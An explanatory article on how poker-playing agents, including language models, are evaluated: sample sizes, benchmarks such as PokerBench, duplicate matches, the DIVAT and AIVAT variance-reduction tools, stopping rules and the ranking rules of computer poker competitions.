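With basic weights, the error for CFR8 was too large for the estimate to be useful. The full method's estimate of CFR8's win rate was more accurate than an estimate of S2298's win rate based on its own winnings. Even so, an error of 80 mbb/hand is larger than the 50 mbb/hand that a professional hopes to win, so 1,000 logged hands would not be enough to distinguish between two good strategies.

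Those results come from complete logs. When Bowling and colleagues hid the cards of opponents who folded, they could apply the luck correction only to hands in which nobody folded, and had to use the plain winnings for the rest. For S2298 this produced a bias of 81 to 96 mbb/hand, which is more than a professional's win rate, and a longer log would not have removed it. Considering all the cards the player could have held, without the luck correction, worked much better and showed no statistically significant bias. When someone folds, the winner takes the same pot whatever the cards were, so hiding the cards affects this method less.

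### Opponents in a log do not react

All of this assumes that the opponent would have played the same way against the new strategy. That is true of PsOpti4, which is static, but much less likely to be true of a person or an adaptive agent.

In the example with 100 hands, the agent's bets may have won 3 big blinds on average because they were rare and the opponent believed them. An opponent who faces three times as many bets may start to call. If the bets then only broke even, the new strategy would win 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 big blinds per hand. That is less than the old strategy's 1, even though the estimate from the log was 2. More hands from the same match would not correct the estimate, because none of them contains the opponent's response to frequent betting.

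A new agent that adapts is also hard to score from a log, because its action probabilities depend on earlier hands, and those hands would have gone differently if it had been playing. In principle, a tester could weight whole matches instead of single hands if the opponent is static, but a match's weight is the product of its hands' weights, so ten hands with a weight of 3 each give a match weight of 59,049.

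Brown and Sandholm followed the usual practice of treating each Pluribus hand as an independent sample, but acknowledged that this may not be exactly right because people may adjust as they play. The published hands can show whether the professionals changed their play during the match, but not what they would have done against a different program.

Logs are still useful to an adaptive agent. Bowling and colleagues suggest that an agent could play one strategy while using the same hands to estimate how well several others would do, then switch to whichever looks best against the current opponent. Only further play can show whether the opponent adjusts after the switch.

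### Tests built from fixed decisions

A tester can evaluate an agent without matches by giving it poker situations and comparing its choices with those of a solver, a program that computes an approximate equilibrium. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) has 11,000 situations, 1,000 before the flop and 10,000 after it. Each one gives the agent's cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. The agent gets one score for choosing the right kind of action and a stricter one that also requires the right bet size.

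Zhuang and colleagues chose the situations so that folding, calling, checking, and betting or raising are each the right answer a quarter of the time. Without this balancing, an agent that always folded would have been right close to 90% of the time. They also kept only situations in which the solver chooses one action more than half the time.

Tests on logged hands are fast and inexpensive, and they can identify a specific fault where a win rate would only suggest that one exists. In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a ten and a nine on a flop of eight, six and five, facing a raise. The solver never folds there, because a seven would complete a straight and several other cards would improve the hand. GPT-5.5 gave folding a probability of 88%.

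PokerBench accepts only one kind of action in each situation, even where an equilibrium strategy mixes two. Suppose the solver bets 60% of the time and checks 40%. PokerBench marks a check as wrong even though, against an equilibrium opponent, checking wins as much on average as betting. A perfect equilibrium player would therefore lose the point 40% of the time, while an agent that always bets would get full marks despite betting too often. Zhuang and colleagues argue that doing well on PokerBench is necessary for minimising losses against an equilibrium player. That is true where one action is clearly best, but not where the equilibrium strategy mixes.

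Wang and colleagues therefore compared the agent's probability for each action with the solver's. If the solver bets 60% of the time, an agent that always bets picks the solver's favourite action but is off by 40 percentage points on each action. An agent that bets 45% of the time picks the wrong favourite but is off by only 15. Across eight configurations of recent language models, the model's favourite action matched the solver's 57.2% of the time. Comparing probabilities is a better test of how closely an agent follows an equilibrium, though Wang and colleagues treat winning against a particular imperfect opponent as a separate question.

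Zhuang and colleagues checked their scores against actual play. They took three versions of a Llama model from different stages of training on solved hands and had each pair play 50,000 hands heads-up. The version with the higher PokerBench score won each match by 25 to 51 big blinds per 100 hands. However, all three were versions of one program, so the test has the same drawbacks as the Alberta group's internal experiments.

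The best of them, a Llama model, chose the right kind of action in 81% of the PokerBench situations, compared with 66% for GPT-4, but it lost to GPT-4 by 22 big blinds per 100 hands. The match lasted only 1,000 hands, too few to establish which was the better player. One possible explanation from the log is that GPT-4 often made a "donk bet", a bet into the player who had been the aggressor in the previous round. Solvers seldom do this, so the Llama model had seen few examples in training, and GPT-4 won every hand in which it made such a bet. PokerBench had not tested how the Llama model would respond, because the benchmark's situations also assume that both players have followed the solver.

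There are other reasons the scores might not carry over to a match. The solutions in PokerBench are for six-player tables, where players fold many more hands before the flop than heads-up, so a bet from the same seat tends to mean stronger cards. PokerBench also uses a balanced mix of situations, which does not reflect how often each one comes up, and it counts a mistake that costs a tenth of a big blind the same as one that costs fifty big blinds.

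A more basic problem for testing an adaptive agent is that the situations come with no history of earlier hands, so the agent has nothing to adapt to. If a tester added a history, the answer key would be wrong. For example, a player with a bluff-catcher should fold to an opponent who has rarely bluffed, but the test would mark the fold as a mistake if the solver usually calls there.

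## Separating skill from luck

The average win rate at the end of a match reflects both the difference in skill and the luck of the cards. A tester can play more hands so that the luck averages out, or estimate the luck in each hand and subtract it. This section covers both approaches only for matches between static agents, where the expected win rate stays the same throughout. If an agent learns during the match, its expected win rate can change, so there is no single value to estimate.

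### How many hands it takes to detect an edge

The standard deviation per hand, σ, measures how widely the results of single hands vary around their average. The Alberta group illustrated its effect simply, by having a program that always calls play one that always raises. Neither ever folds, so every pot grows to 14 small bets. Each player wins or loses 7 small bets per hand, except in the roughly 4% of hands that are tied. That gives σ = √(0.96 × 49), or about 6.9 small bets per hand.

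Neither program can have an edge, because the outcome depends only on the cards. Yet in the group's first two matches, of 100,000 hands each, one program finished ahead by 0.026 and 0.030 small bets per hand. During one stretch of 10,000 hands, it won about 0.25 small bets per hand, five times what a good professional might earn.

Over n independent hands, the average has a standard deviation of σ/√n, known as the *standard error*. About 95% of matches end within 1.96 standard errors of the true win rate. For an observed win rate μ to stand out from zero, it has to exceed 1.96σ/√n, which means playing at least

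n = (1.96 × σ ÷ μ)² hands.

In limit hold'em between realistic players, σ is typically around 6 small bets, so detecting an edge of 0.05 small bets per hand takes about 55,000 hands. A match of that length would still miss the edge about half the time, because about half of all matches end with a win rate below the true one. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting the edge has to replace 1.96 with 2.8, which roughly doubles the number of hands to 113,000.

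No-limit results vary more. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) discusses a match in which the program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands. Even after 80,000 hands, the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. These figures imply a σ of about 13 big blinds per hand. A later program, Libratus, beat professionals by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) gives a significance level for that result that implies a σ of about 14.

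With a σ of 13, the formula gives:

| True edge (bb/100) | Hands for an even chance of detecting it | Hands for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16,000 | 33,000 |
| 10 | 65,000 | 132,000 |
| 5 | 260,000 | 530,000 |
| 1 | 6.5 million | 13 million |

Detecting an edge half as large takes four times as many hands. The number of hands needed is also proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so a method that removes two thirds of the deviation needs only about one ninth as many hands.

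### What the PokerBattle.ai ranking meant

In 2025 nine language models played no-limit hold'em against each other on PokerBattle.ai, a site built by the developer Max Pavlov. They played at four nine-player tables at once, according to Rocking Robots' *LLMs sit down at the poker table and show their limits*. Each model had a bankroll of $100,000 in play money and sat down with $2,000, or 100 big blinds, which the site topped up automatically. The blinds were $10 and $20, according to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*.

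SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* quotes a table in which OpenAI's o3 finished $36,691 up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished $33,641 up, after 3,799 hands each. TechPlugged's *OpenAI’s o3 beats Google, Meta, and Grok in an all-AI poker tournament* reports the same profits. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* attributes o3's win to playing the most consistent game.

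The gap between the top two was $3,050, or 152.5 big blinds. Over 3,799 hands, that comes to 4.0 bb/100.

Results at a nine-player table with 100-big-blind stacks probably vary less than in the heads-up matches against professionals, so suppose the standard deviation, σ, was 10 big blinds per hand. Each model's win rate then has a standard error of 16 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). The standard error of the gap between two models is larger, about 24 bb/100, because luck affects both win rates and one player's good luck is partly the others' bad luck. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −44 to +52 bb/100. Two equally good models would finish at least as far apart as these did 87% of the time.

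The order of the top two is therefore almost meaningless. Even if σ were only 5, the standard error would be three times the gap. With a σ of 10, it would take more than half a million hands to show that a gap of 4 bb/100 was real.

A single pot could have reversed the order. Losing an all-in pot for full stacks instead of winning it lowers a player's total by $4,000, more than the $3,050 gap between the two models' totals. TechPlugged reports that o3 won three of the five largest pots.

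The contest did provide evidence for larger differences. On the same assumption, o3's win rate of 48 bb/100 is about three standard errors above zero, which is fairly convincing even for the best of nine players. Meta's Llama 4 lost its whole bankroll of 5,000 big blinds in at most 3,799 hands, a rate of at least 130 bb/100. Luck is very unlikely to explain the gap between Llama 4 and o3. But o3 was only 10 bb/100 ahead of Grok in third place, less than half a standard error. Rocking Robots reports that an analyst, Livschitz, considers 3,800 hands too small a sample.

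These figures are calculated as if each model's strategy stayed fixed. The models could see statistics on each other's play, so some may have adjusted to their opponents during the week.

### Duplicate matches

In a duplicate match, the tester adds up each agent's winnings from both plays of the same cards, so neither agent benefits from being dealt better cards.

In the first play, Alfred held an ace and king against Betty's seven and six, and lost 11 small bets when a four on the river completed her straight. In the replay, they swap cards. If each bets as the other did the first time, Alfred wins back his 11 small bets, and the bad river card has no effect on the score.

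Now suppose that in the replay Alfred folds the seven and six on the turn, where Betty called. He loses the 5 small bets he has already put in and never sees the four. His total for the two hands is −11 − 5 = −16.

Yet folding was the better decision against a pair of kings. Only four of the 44 possible river cards would have won, and on the other 40 Betty would have given up after losing 7 small bets. Alfred's total would then have been 7 − 5 = +2. Over all 44 cards, his average for the pair of hands is (40 × 2 − 4 × 16)/44, or about +0.36. Folding gains him a little on average, but this time he finished the pair 16 small bets behind.

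In a duplicate match, the luck of the cards cancels only while both agents play the same cards in the same way. Once one folds where the other plays on, the remaining cards affect only one of the two hands and add noise to the result. Agents with very different styles diverge early and often, so a duplicate match reduces the noise less when comparing them.

A duplicate match also takes twice as many hands, which matters when each hand costs money. A person who replayed a deal would remember the cards, so a match against people needs two human players, who take opposite sides of the same deals without seeing each other's hands.

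### DIVAT: scoring decisions against a baseline

The Alberta group also tried to score the decisions themselves. Its early tool, EVAT, compared each action with the best one for a player who could see everyone's cards. By that standard, Alfred's sensible bet on the river was a mistake, because Betty had just made her straight. A player who is dealt many good but second-best hands scores poorly on such a tool despite playing well.

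DIVAT, the "Ignorant Value Assessment Tool", uses a more realistic comparison. It has a baseline policy, a fixed set of rules for when to bet, raise, call or fold, which looks only at a player's own cards, the shared cards and the betting in the current round. The same rules apply to both players. For each betting round, DIVAT works out:

score for the round = (value after the actual betting) − (value after the betting that the baseline would have produced)

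The values depend on both players' cards. In the simplest version, a player's value is their chance of winning times the pot, minus what they have put in.

On the turn, Betty called two small bets. The pot was then 14, of which she had put in 7, and 4 of the 44 possible river cards would win her the hand, so her expected value was 14 × 4/44 − 7 = −5.73. Suppose the baseline would have folded her hand, for a loss of 5. DIVAT then scores her call at −5.73 + 5 = −0.73 small bets. Both players score zero on the river if the baseline would also have bet, raised and called. Betty's score for the hand is therefore −0.73 even though she won 11, because the lucky four doesn't affect it.

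The more accurate version estimates the value by playing out every possible future card with the baseline's betting. The group showed that this version's average equals the true difference in expected winnings. The baseline need not be very good, because it is applied to both players and its errors largely cancel. In one match of about 7,000 hands, changing the baseline's folding rule on the turn from loose to tight moved the estimated win rate only from 0.0105 to 0.0134 small bets per hand. The win rate calculated from plain winnings was 0.048.

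DIVAT needs a complete log with the folded cards, but it doesn't need to know how likely either player was to take each action.

### PsOpti4 against PsOpti6

The group compared the methods on two versions of its static program PsOpti. PsOpti4 and PsOpti6 played 400,000 deals, then replayed them with the seats exchanged. PsOpti4 won by 0.112 small bets per hand overall. Its plain winnings were 0.104 with one set of cards and 0.120 with the other, so luck still visibly affected the results even over 400,000 hands. DIVAT's two estimates were 0.110 and 0.113.

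The group used the standard deviations to calculate how long a match must be for this edge to be significant at the 95% level. For the duplicate methods, the group counted deals, but the programs play each deal twice, so the last column gives the number of hands played.

| Method | Standard deviation (small bets) | Deals needed | Hands played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain winnings | 4.75 | 7,260 | 7,260 |
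| DIVAT | 1.93 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Duplicate | 1.64 | 870 | 1,740 |
| Duplicate and DIVAT | 1.18 | 450 | 900 |

(The deviations for the duplicate methods are for the average of the two hands in a pair.)

A duplicate match needs fewer deals than DIVAT but almost 50% more hands. This hardly matters for a program that is cheap to run. For a language model with a fee for every hand, DIVAT would be the better choice if the tester has the folded cards.

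DIVAT divides the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by about 6 and the duplicate match by about 8, but together they divide it by only 16 because both remove much of the same luck, such as when a strong hand loses many bets to an even stronger one. The edge in this match was large. With an edge of 0.02 small bets per hand, which the group regarded as the difference between a good player and a very good one, every figure in the table would be about 30 times as large.

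### AIVAT: subtracting the luck

DIVAT removes the luck of the cards, but good players also randomize some of their actions, which adds a second source of luck. For example, an agent that bluffs one time in four may happen to bluff when the opponent has a strong hand. AIVAT, the "action-informed value assessment tool" that Burch and colleagues introduced, corrects for both sources of luck.

AIVAT starts with the chips the agent won in a hand, X. It then adds a correction at each point where something happened at random with known probabilities, such as the deal of a card or the agent's own choice of action. In the simplified form that Li and colleagues give, the corrected score is

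Y = X + Σ [(p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₖvₖ) − v(what happened)]

The sum runs over these random points. At each one, p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the k possible outcomes, and v₁ to vₖ are estimates of how much the agent will win in the hand after each outcome. These estimates come from a *value function*, which is often based on a program's results when playing against itself. The bracket subtracts the agent's expected winnings after the random event from its expected winnings before it, so the correction is negative when the event was lucky.

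Suppose two players are all-in for 100 chips each before the last card, and one has an 80% chance of winning. The value function gives that player +100 for a win and −100 for a loss, so their expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = +60.

- If the player wins, the score is 100 + (60 − 100) = +60.
- If the player loses, the score is −100 + (60 + 100) = +60.

The last card no longer makes any difference.

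The same calculation works for a bluff. Suppose an agent bluffs 25% of the time with a certain hand and otherwise checks, and against the opponent's actual cards a bluff is worth −30 chips and a check −10. The weighted average is −15. If the agent bluffs, AIVAT adds 15 chips to its result, and if it checks, AIVAT subtracts 5.

#### Why a poor value function does no harm on average

Suppose the value function in the all-in example wrongly gives +50 for a win and −50 for a loss. Its average before the card is dealt is then +30. A win scores 100 + (30 − 50) = +80, and a loss scores −100 + (30 + 50) = −20. The two scores are no longer equal, but their average is still correct, at 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 20 = +60. The standard deviation is 40 chips, half what it would be without the correction.

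A value function with the signs reversed, −100 for a win and +100 for a loss, still gives the right average, but the scores become +140 and −260 and the standard deviation doubles to 160.

Whatever numbers the value function contains, the average of v(what happened) over all the possible outcomes is exactly p₁v₁ + … + pₖvₖ. Each correction is therefore zero on average, and so is their sum. Burch and colleagues point out that, as a result, an agent cannot improve its expected score by changing its play to suit the method.

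This correction is accurate only if the probabilities are right. If the tester wrongly believed that the all-in player had a 50% chance of winning, the calculated average before the card would be zero, and so would the corrected score, instead of +60, whether the player won or lost. Playing more hands would not remove this error.

The probabilities of the cards are always known, but correcting for luck in the players' actions requires the strategy of at least one player. A language model, like a person, usually can't supply its own, so *PokerSkill* describes the correction in GTO Wizard's benchmark as relying on the strategy of the benchmark's own program. AIVAT makes no correction at the decisions of a player whose strategy is unknown. If neither strategy is known, it can correct only for the cards and reduces to an older method called MIVAT.

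The full version of AIVAT also averages over all the private cards the known player could have held, as Bowling and colleagues did with logged hands. If the tester knew every player's strategy and had a perfect value function, the corrected result of each hand would exactly equal the true win rate. Li and colleagues used this property to check their software on Leduc poker, and the corrected results of all 200 test hands matched the true win rate to about 15 decimal places.

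AIVAT can reverse the conclusion drawn from a match's chip count. Kim and Sandholm (2026) recall in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that Pluribus lost chips overall in its match against five professionals at a time, but AIVAT showed that it had been the better player.

### Why the reported savings differ

Three papers from 2026 give different figures for how much AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed in heads-up no-limit hold'em. Provost and colleagues report a threefold reduction in standard deviation, which means about a tenth as many hands. *PokerSkill* reports a reduction in hands of about thirtyfold. Li and colleagues found a median reduction of 54-fold across 15 configurations of language-model agents, ranging from 24 to 86.

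This may be partly because the papers compare AIVAT with different baselines. *PokerSkill* measures against "raw duplicate outcomes", and a duplicate match would already have removed some luck. But it also equates the saving with thirty times as many hands of raw play, so the comparison isn't entirely clear.

AIVAT also removes more of the luck when its value estimates are better. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes a test on a million hands that a fairly simple agent played against itself. AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 68%, which means a tenth as many hands are needed for the same precision. The reduction was larger with DeepStack because its value estimates were better.

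A third reason is that the saving in hands depends on which agent is playing. The standard errors published by Provost and colleagues show how much luck remained after the correction. Over 5,000 hands, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting had a standard error of 3 bb/100, which implies a corrected standard deviation of about 2 big blinds per hand. The corresponding deviation was 6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 for GPT-4. If plain winnings had a deviation of 13, as in the matches against professionals, the correction would reduce the number of hands needed almost fortyfold for GPT-5.3 but only about fivefold for Claude Opus 4.6.

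These figures are only rough, because the plain deviation probably varies between models as well. A model that plays strangely may reach situations that the value function misjudges, and AIVAT can't correct for the model's own random choices. The standard error of the corrected scores is a safer guide than a general claim about how many hands the method saves.

Those standard errors are also too large to rank the top models reliably. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.3 lost 16 bb/100 and GPT-5.4 lost 17.8, a gap of 1.8 with a standard error of 4.8. If the true gap is 1.8, an even chance of detecting it would require about 135,000 hands per model, 27 times as many as were played. At the prices Provost and colleagues paid, that would cost about $80,000. The benchmark can distinguish GPT-5.3 from GPT-4, which lost 136 bb/100.

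### Choosing the value function after the match

A poor value function leaves the score correct on average only if the tester chooses it without seeing the results. In the all-in example, suppose the tester wants a high score and already knows the result. If the player won, setting the value of a loss 500 chips above the value of a win gives a score of +200. If the player lost, setting the value of a win 500 chips above the value of a loss gives +300. Both scores are higher than any real result the player could have had.

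Kim and Sandholm demonstrated an extreme case of this with the 10,000 published Pluribus hands. They gave the value function a separate adjustable number for every situation that came up in the hands or could have come up at one of the random points. They then adjusted these numbers to make the corrected scores vary as little as possible. The resulting scores showed all 14 players, including Pluribus, winning more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss.

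Next, Kim and Sandholm adjusted the value function to make a chosen player look good or bad. After ten rounds, Pluribus was a highly significant winner under one value function and a highly significant loser under another in the same 10,000 hands, with an average more than 90 standard errors from zero in both cases. They stress that the original analysis of Pluribus was correct and that they used its hands only as an example.

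A tester could make a milder version of this mistake in good faith, for instance by trying several value functions and keeping the one with the smallest error. Kim and Sandholm therefore recommend fixing the value function before looking at the evaluation hands. Li and colleagues show that it is enough for the value function used on each hand to depend only on earlier hands, so it can keep learning during the match. In two tests on Leduc poker where the initial value function was based on the wrong kind of opponent, this learning recovered 77% to 79% of the possible improvement.

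### Stopping when the score looks good

The ordinary 95% interval is valid if the tester checks it once, after a number of hands chosen in advance. Because collecting hands takes time and money, a tester may instead check the score repeatedly and stop as soon as the result is significant. Each extra check increases the chance of getting a significant result by luck. If the match and the checks continued forever, the interval would almost certainly exclude the true win rate at some point.

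Li and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation. They shifted the AIVAT scores from 71,439 real hands so that each of the 15 runs averaged exactly zero. From this pool they drew 2,000 imaginary leaderboard entries of up to 5,000 hands each. A simulated tester checked the ordinary interval after every hand from the 30th onwards and stopped as soon as it excluded zero.

The tester declared a winner or loser in 1,227 of the 2,000 entries, a false-positive rate of 61%. Half of these false positives occurred within 59 hands. AIVAT did not prevent them, because they result from when the tester stops.

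One remedy is to fix the number of hands in advance and play them all, as the organisers did with Libratus. Another is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one after each hand, with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true win rate. The tester can then check the results as often as they like and stop at any time.

The price is a wider interval. Li and colleagues mainly use an approximate version whose half-width after t hands is

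σ × √[2(tρ² + 1)/(t²ρ²) × ln(√(tρ² + 1)/α)]

Here α is 0.05 for a 95% sequence, σ is the standard deviation estimated so far, and ρ sets the point in the match at which the interval is tightest. Even at that point, the interval extends about 3 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. A tester who uses it needs around 2.4 times as many hands for the same precision as one who fixes the length in advance, but can stop early if the difference is large.

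When Li and colleagues recomputed this interval at the moments when the simulated tester had stopped, it overturned all but one of the 1,227 false results. It could also detect real differences. They added an edge of 10 bb/100 to the scores, and a tester using the confidence sequence found it in 81% of entries within 5,000 hands, typically after about 960. The tester found an edge of 20 bb/100 in every entry, typically after 173 hands.

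When a tester used the approximate version to monitor all 5,000 hands, it gave false positives in 10.4% of entries, twice the intended rate. Li and colleagues also tested an exact version, which gave none. But the exact version's width depends on the most a player could win or lose in one hand, which is 200 big blinds in this format. It therefore needs at least 2,950 hands to reach a precision of ±1 big blind per hand, no matter how little the scores vary.

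This is why AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed far more with the approximate sequence than with the exact one. To reach ±1 big blind per hand, plain winnings took a median of 74 times as many hands as corrected scores with the approximate sequence, but only 1.37 times as many with the exact one. That target is very loose, because one big blind per hand is 100 bb/100, more than a player loses by folding every hand. If corrected scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 big blinds, roughly that of the best agent in *PokerSkill*, the approximate sequence would need about 8,000 hands to reach ±5 bb/100.

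Li and colleagues recommend that anyone who stops a match early publish the corrected score of every hand played, along with the stopping rule and the interval's settings. Others can then recompute the interval without playing more hands. A final win rate and a number of hands are not enough, because they don't show how many times the tester checked the results.

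## How competitions turn matches into a ranking

A competition with 13 agents produces 78 win rates, one for every pair, and its organisers need a rule that turns them into a ranking. Two reasonable rules can give different winners from the same matches. Under some rules, an agent can also rise several places because of which other agents entered, without playing differently.

### The Annual Computer Poker Competition

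The Annual Computer Poker Competition ran from 2006 to 2018, usually alongside a large artificial intelligence conference. Anyone could enter, and hobbyists competed against university groups. *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008) lists entrants from universities in San Diego, Bucharest and Minnesota.

Littman and Zinkevich report in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* that five teams took part in the first edition and played only heads-up limit hold'em. The organisers later added no-limit and three-player limit hold'em. The University of Alberta also lists three-player Kuhn poker among the 2014 events.

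Entrants submitted their programs, and the organisers ran the matches. In 2016 the rules limited each program to 200 gigabytes of storage and also limited its processing. Spice reported that, because of these limits, Baby Tartanian8 was a smaller version of a larger program and had to do without sophisticated computation during play. The competition therefore ranked what each team could fit within the limits. Teams could use much more computing power to prepare. Brown and Sandholm computed the original Tartanian8 strategy on a supercomputer.

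In 2006 each pair of agents in the main event played 40,000 hands. The organisers divided these into 20 duplicate matches, each with 1,000 deals played from both sides, and reset the agents after every 1,000 hands. Repeating the match 20 times let them estimate how much luck remained in the result. The organisers of later editions published the logs, which contain most of the hands in the public collections.

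It is unclear why the Annual Computer Poker Competition stopped, but money was short towards the end. In *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*, Waugh (2017) apologised for publishing the results late and said that running the event within its budget had taken a lot of work. He could not say when the benchmark server would be available, again because of the budget. The latest message listed on the competition's mailing list is from December 2018.

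Students still hold contests between poker programs. In November 2026, teams from Harvard, MIT and other Boston-area schools competed in a regional round of No Limit, a US tournament with a $100,000 grand prize (Sreedhar, 2026, *Sequoia, OpenAI, and Citadel Host Pokerbot Tournament at Harvard*). The top five teams from each of three regionals went on to a final in San Francisco.

### Total bankroll and instant runoff

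The competition usually had two rankings for each form of poker. Under *total bankroll*, an agent's score is its average win rate over all the other entrants:

score of agent i = (sum of u(i, j) over every other agent j) ÷ (number of other agents)

The highest score wins. *Instant runoff*, a method borrowed from elections, starts with the same scores but repeatedly removes the lowest agent and recalculates the averages without its matches, until one agent is left. (In 2008 the organisers used a variant that counted wins and losses against each opponent instead of chips.)

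The names of the 2007 events show what kind of agent each rule was meant for. The University of Alberta lists them as "Limit Equilibrium" and "Limit Bankroll", and a different Alberta program won each. Rubin and Watson, in a 2011 review of computer poker, describe the bankroll event as rewarding agents that exploit others as much as possible. A near-equilibrium agent wins less from weak opponents than an exploitative one can, so it may rank low in the bankroll event even if it loses to no one.

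Such an agent is much safer in a runoff. One player's gain is another's loss, so the scores in any round add up to zero, and the lowest score can't be positive. An agent that beats every remaining opponent always has a positive score, so it is never eliminated and wins the runoff even if all its wins are tiny. An exact equilibrium strategy in heads-up poker never loses in the long run, so a runoff could eliminate it only if all the remaining agents were tied at zero.

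Competition entries only approximate an equilibrium, and a program with a smaller worst-case loss will not necessarily do better against the other entries. At a 2012 symposium, Michael Johanson of the Alberta group showed that the programs closest to equilibrium had not always won the earlier limit runoffs.

### A cycle in the 2006 results

The 2006 main event ranked agents by total bankroll. Its four entrants were Hyperborean, from Alberta; BluffBot, a hobby program; Monash BPP, from Monash University in Australia; and Teddy, by Morten Lynge of Denmark. The table gives each agent's winnings against each opponent in small bets per hand.

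| Agent | Against Hyperborean | Against BluffBot | Against Monash | Against Teddy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | – | +0.05 | +0.72 | +0.41 | +0.39 |
| BluffBot | −0.05 | – | +0.53 | −0.19 | +0.10 |
| Monash | −0.72 | −0.53 | – | +1.17 | −0.03 |
| Teddy | −0.41 | +0.19 | −1.17 | – | −0.46 |

Hyperborean beat the other three agents. Among those three, BluffBot beat Monash, Monash beat Teddy, and Teddy beat BluffBot, so no ranking can place each of them above only agents it beat. Luck is not a plausible explanation for these three results, because the smallest margin, 0.19, is more than six standard errors.

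Total bankroll still ranks the agents, but the ranking depends heavily on individual matches. Teddy finished 0.56 small bets per hand behind BluffBot, mainly because it lost more than one small bet per hand to Monash. Without Monash in the competition, Teddy would have averaged −0.11 and BluffBot −0.12. That difference of about 0.01 is well within a standard error of 0.03, so the two would have been level.

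If three people had entered identical copies of Teddy, the copies would have broken even against each other on average, and each would have lost 1.17 to Monash.

| Agent | Average in the real field | Without Monash | With three Teddys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | +0.39 | +0.23 | +0.40 |
| BluffBot | +0.10 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Monash | −0.03 | – | +0.45 |
| Teddy | −0.46 | −0.11 | −0.28 each |

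With three Teddys in the field, Monash would have won the tournament. It lost heavily to both Hyperborean and BluffBot, but three of its five matches would have been against Teddy, which it beat by 1.17 sb/hand. At the measured win rates, its lead over Hyperborean would be just under two standard errors. A fourth Teddy would have put Monash further ahead, at 0.57 against 0.40.

Hyperborean still wins under instant runoff. The Teddys have the lowest scores in the opening rounds and are eliminated one after another. Monash is eliminated next, with an average of −0.62 against Hyperborean and BluffBot, and Hyperborean then beats BluffBot by 0.05.

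Copies can't stop Hyperborean from winning the runoff, because it beat every opponent. When no agent does that, copies can change the result of a runoff too. Removing Hyperborean from the 2006 field leaves only the cycle. With one entry each, Teddy goes out first and BluffBot beats Monash in the final. With four copies of BluffBot, Monash loses to all four and averages −0.19, below Teddy's −0.08, so Monash goes out first. Teddy then beats every remaining BluffBot and takes the title that BluffBot would have won with a single entry.

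Littman and Zinkevich also describe a smaller event in 2006 that counted how many opponents each agent beat. Hyperborean won all three of its series, BluffBot two, and GS2, from Carnegie Mellon, one. Counting wins gives weak opponents less influence, since beating one by 1.17 counts no more than beating it by 0.01. But it can't rank agents that beat each other in a cycle. In the main event, BluffBot, Monash and Teddy each beat one opponent and lost to two, so counting wins would have left them tied for second.

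### When the two rules disagreed

The same program often wins under both the total bankroll and runoff rules. Tartanian7 won both no-limit events in 2014, and its successor, Baby Tartanian8, won both in 2016 after the organisers corrected an error in the seeds, as the San Diego Supercomputer Center reported. But in limit hold'em in 2010, PULPO won on total bankroll and Rockhopper won the runoff, according to the University of Alberta's *news 2010* (2010). The Alberta group entered a separate version of Hyperborean for each rule, and the two versions came second and third.

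A clearer case came in 2012, when Hyperborean won the no-limit runoff without losing a one-on-one match, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, written by a member of the Alberta team. On total bankroll it came second to Rod Byrnes's Little.Rock, which had taken a lot of chips from some of the weaker entries, while Hyperborean was not designed to exploit its opponents' weaknesses.

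The heads-up limit events that year went differently. In the total bankroll event, the Alberta team entered a program that generated new strategies during the competition to win more from particular opponents. It did win more from a few of them, but it finished fourth, and in many cases the team's ordinary near-equilibrium strategy would have done better. The writer suspected that many other entrants were also close to equilibrium, which left little to exploit. Slumbot, a near-equilibrium program that took four months to compute on low-end machines, won both heads-up limit events. An adaptive agent therefore gains an advantage in a bankroll ranking only if enough entrants have weaknesses it can find.

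The 2017 no-limit results give both rankings in full. The table shows the top seven agents by total bankroll, in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand).

| Agent | Total bankroll place | Average against the field | Runoff place | Average against agents placed higher in the runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermission | 1 | +330 | 1 | – |
| PokerBot5 | 2 | +327 | 5 | −209 |
| Feste | 3 | +305 | 2 | −35 |
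| HITCZ | 4 | +246 | 3 | −68 |
| RobotShark | 5 | +245 | 4 | −48 |
| ASHE | 6 | +139 | 8 | −198 |
| Slumbot | 7 | +34 | 6 | −107 |

PokerBot5 came within 3 mbb/hand of winning on total bankroll. Waugh put the confidence in the order of the top two at only just over 65%, and thought that playing enough extra hands to settle it would take too many resources. But PokerBot5 lost an average of 209 mbb/hand to the four agents that outlasted it in the runoff, about four times what a professional hopes to win. To reach its overall average, it must have won nearly 600 mbb/hand from the other eight, compared with the 750 it would have won from an opponent who folded every hand. The 600 figure is approximate because RobotShark's team entered a different version for each rule.

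When six agents were left in the runoff, Slumbot went out with the lowest average, −107 mbb/hand, because of its match against PokerBot5. PokerBot5 was losing far more than that to the top four, so by the same arithmetic it must have beaten Slumbot by at least 300 mbb/hand to stay ahead of it. Slumbot therefore lost less than 60 mbb/hand, on average, to the top four, a much better result than PokerBot5's.

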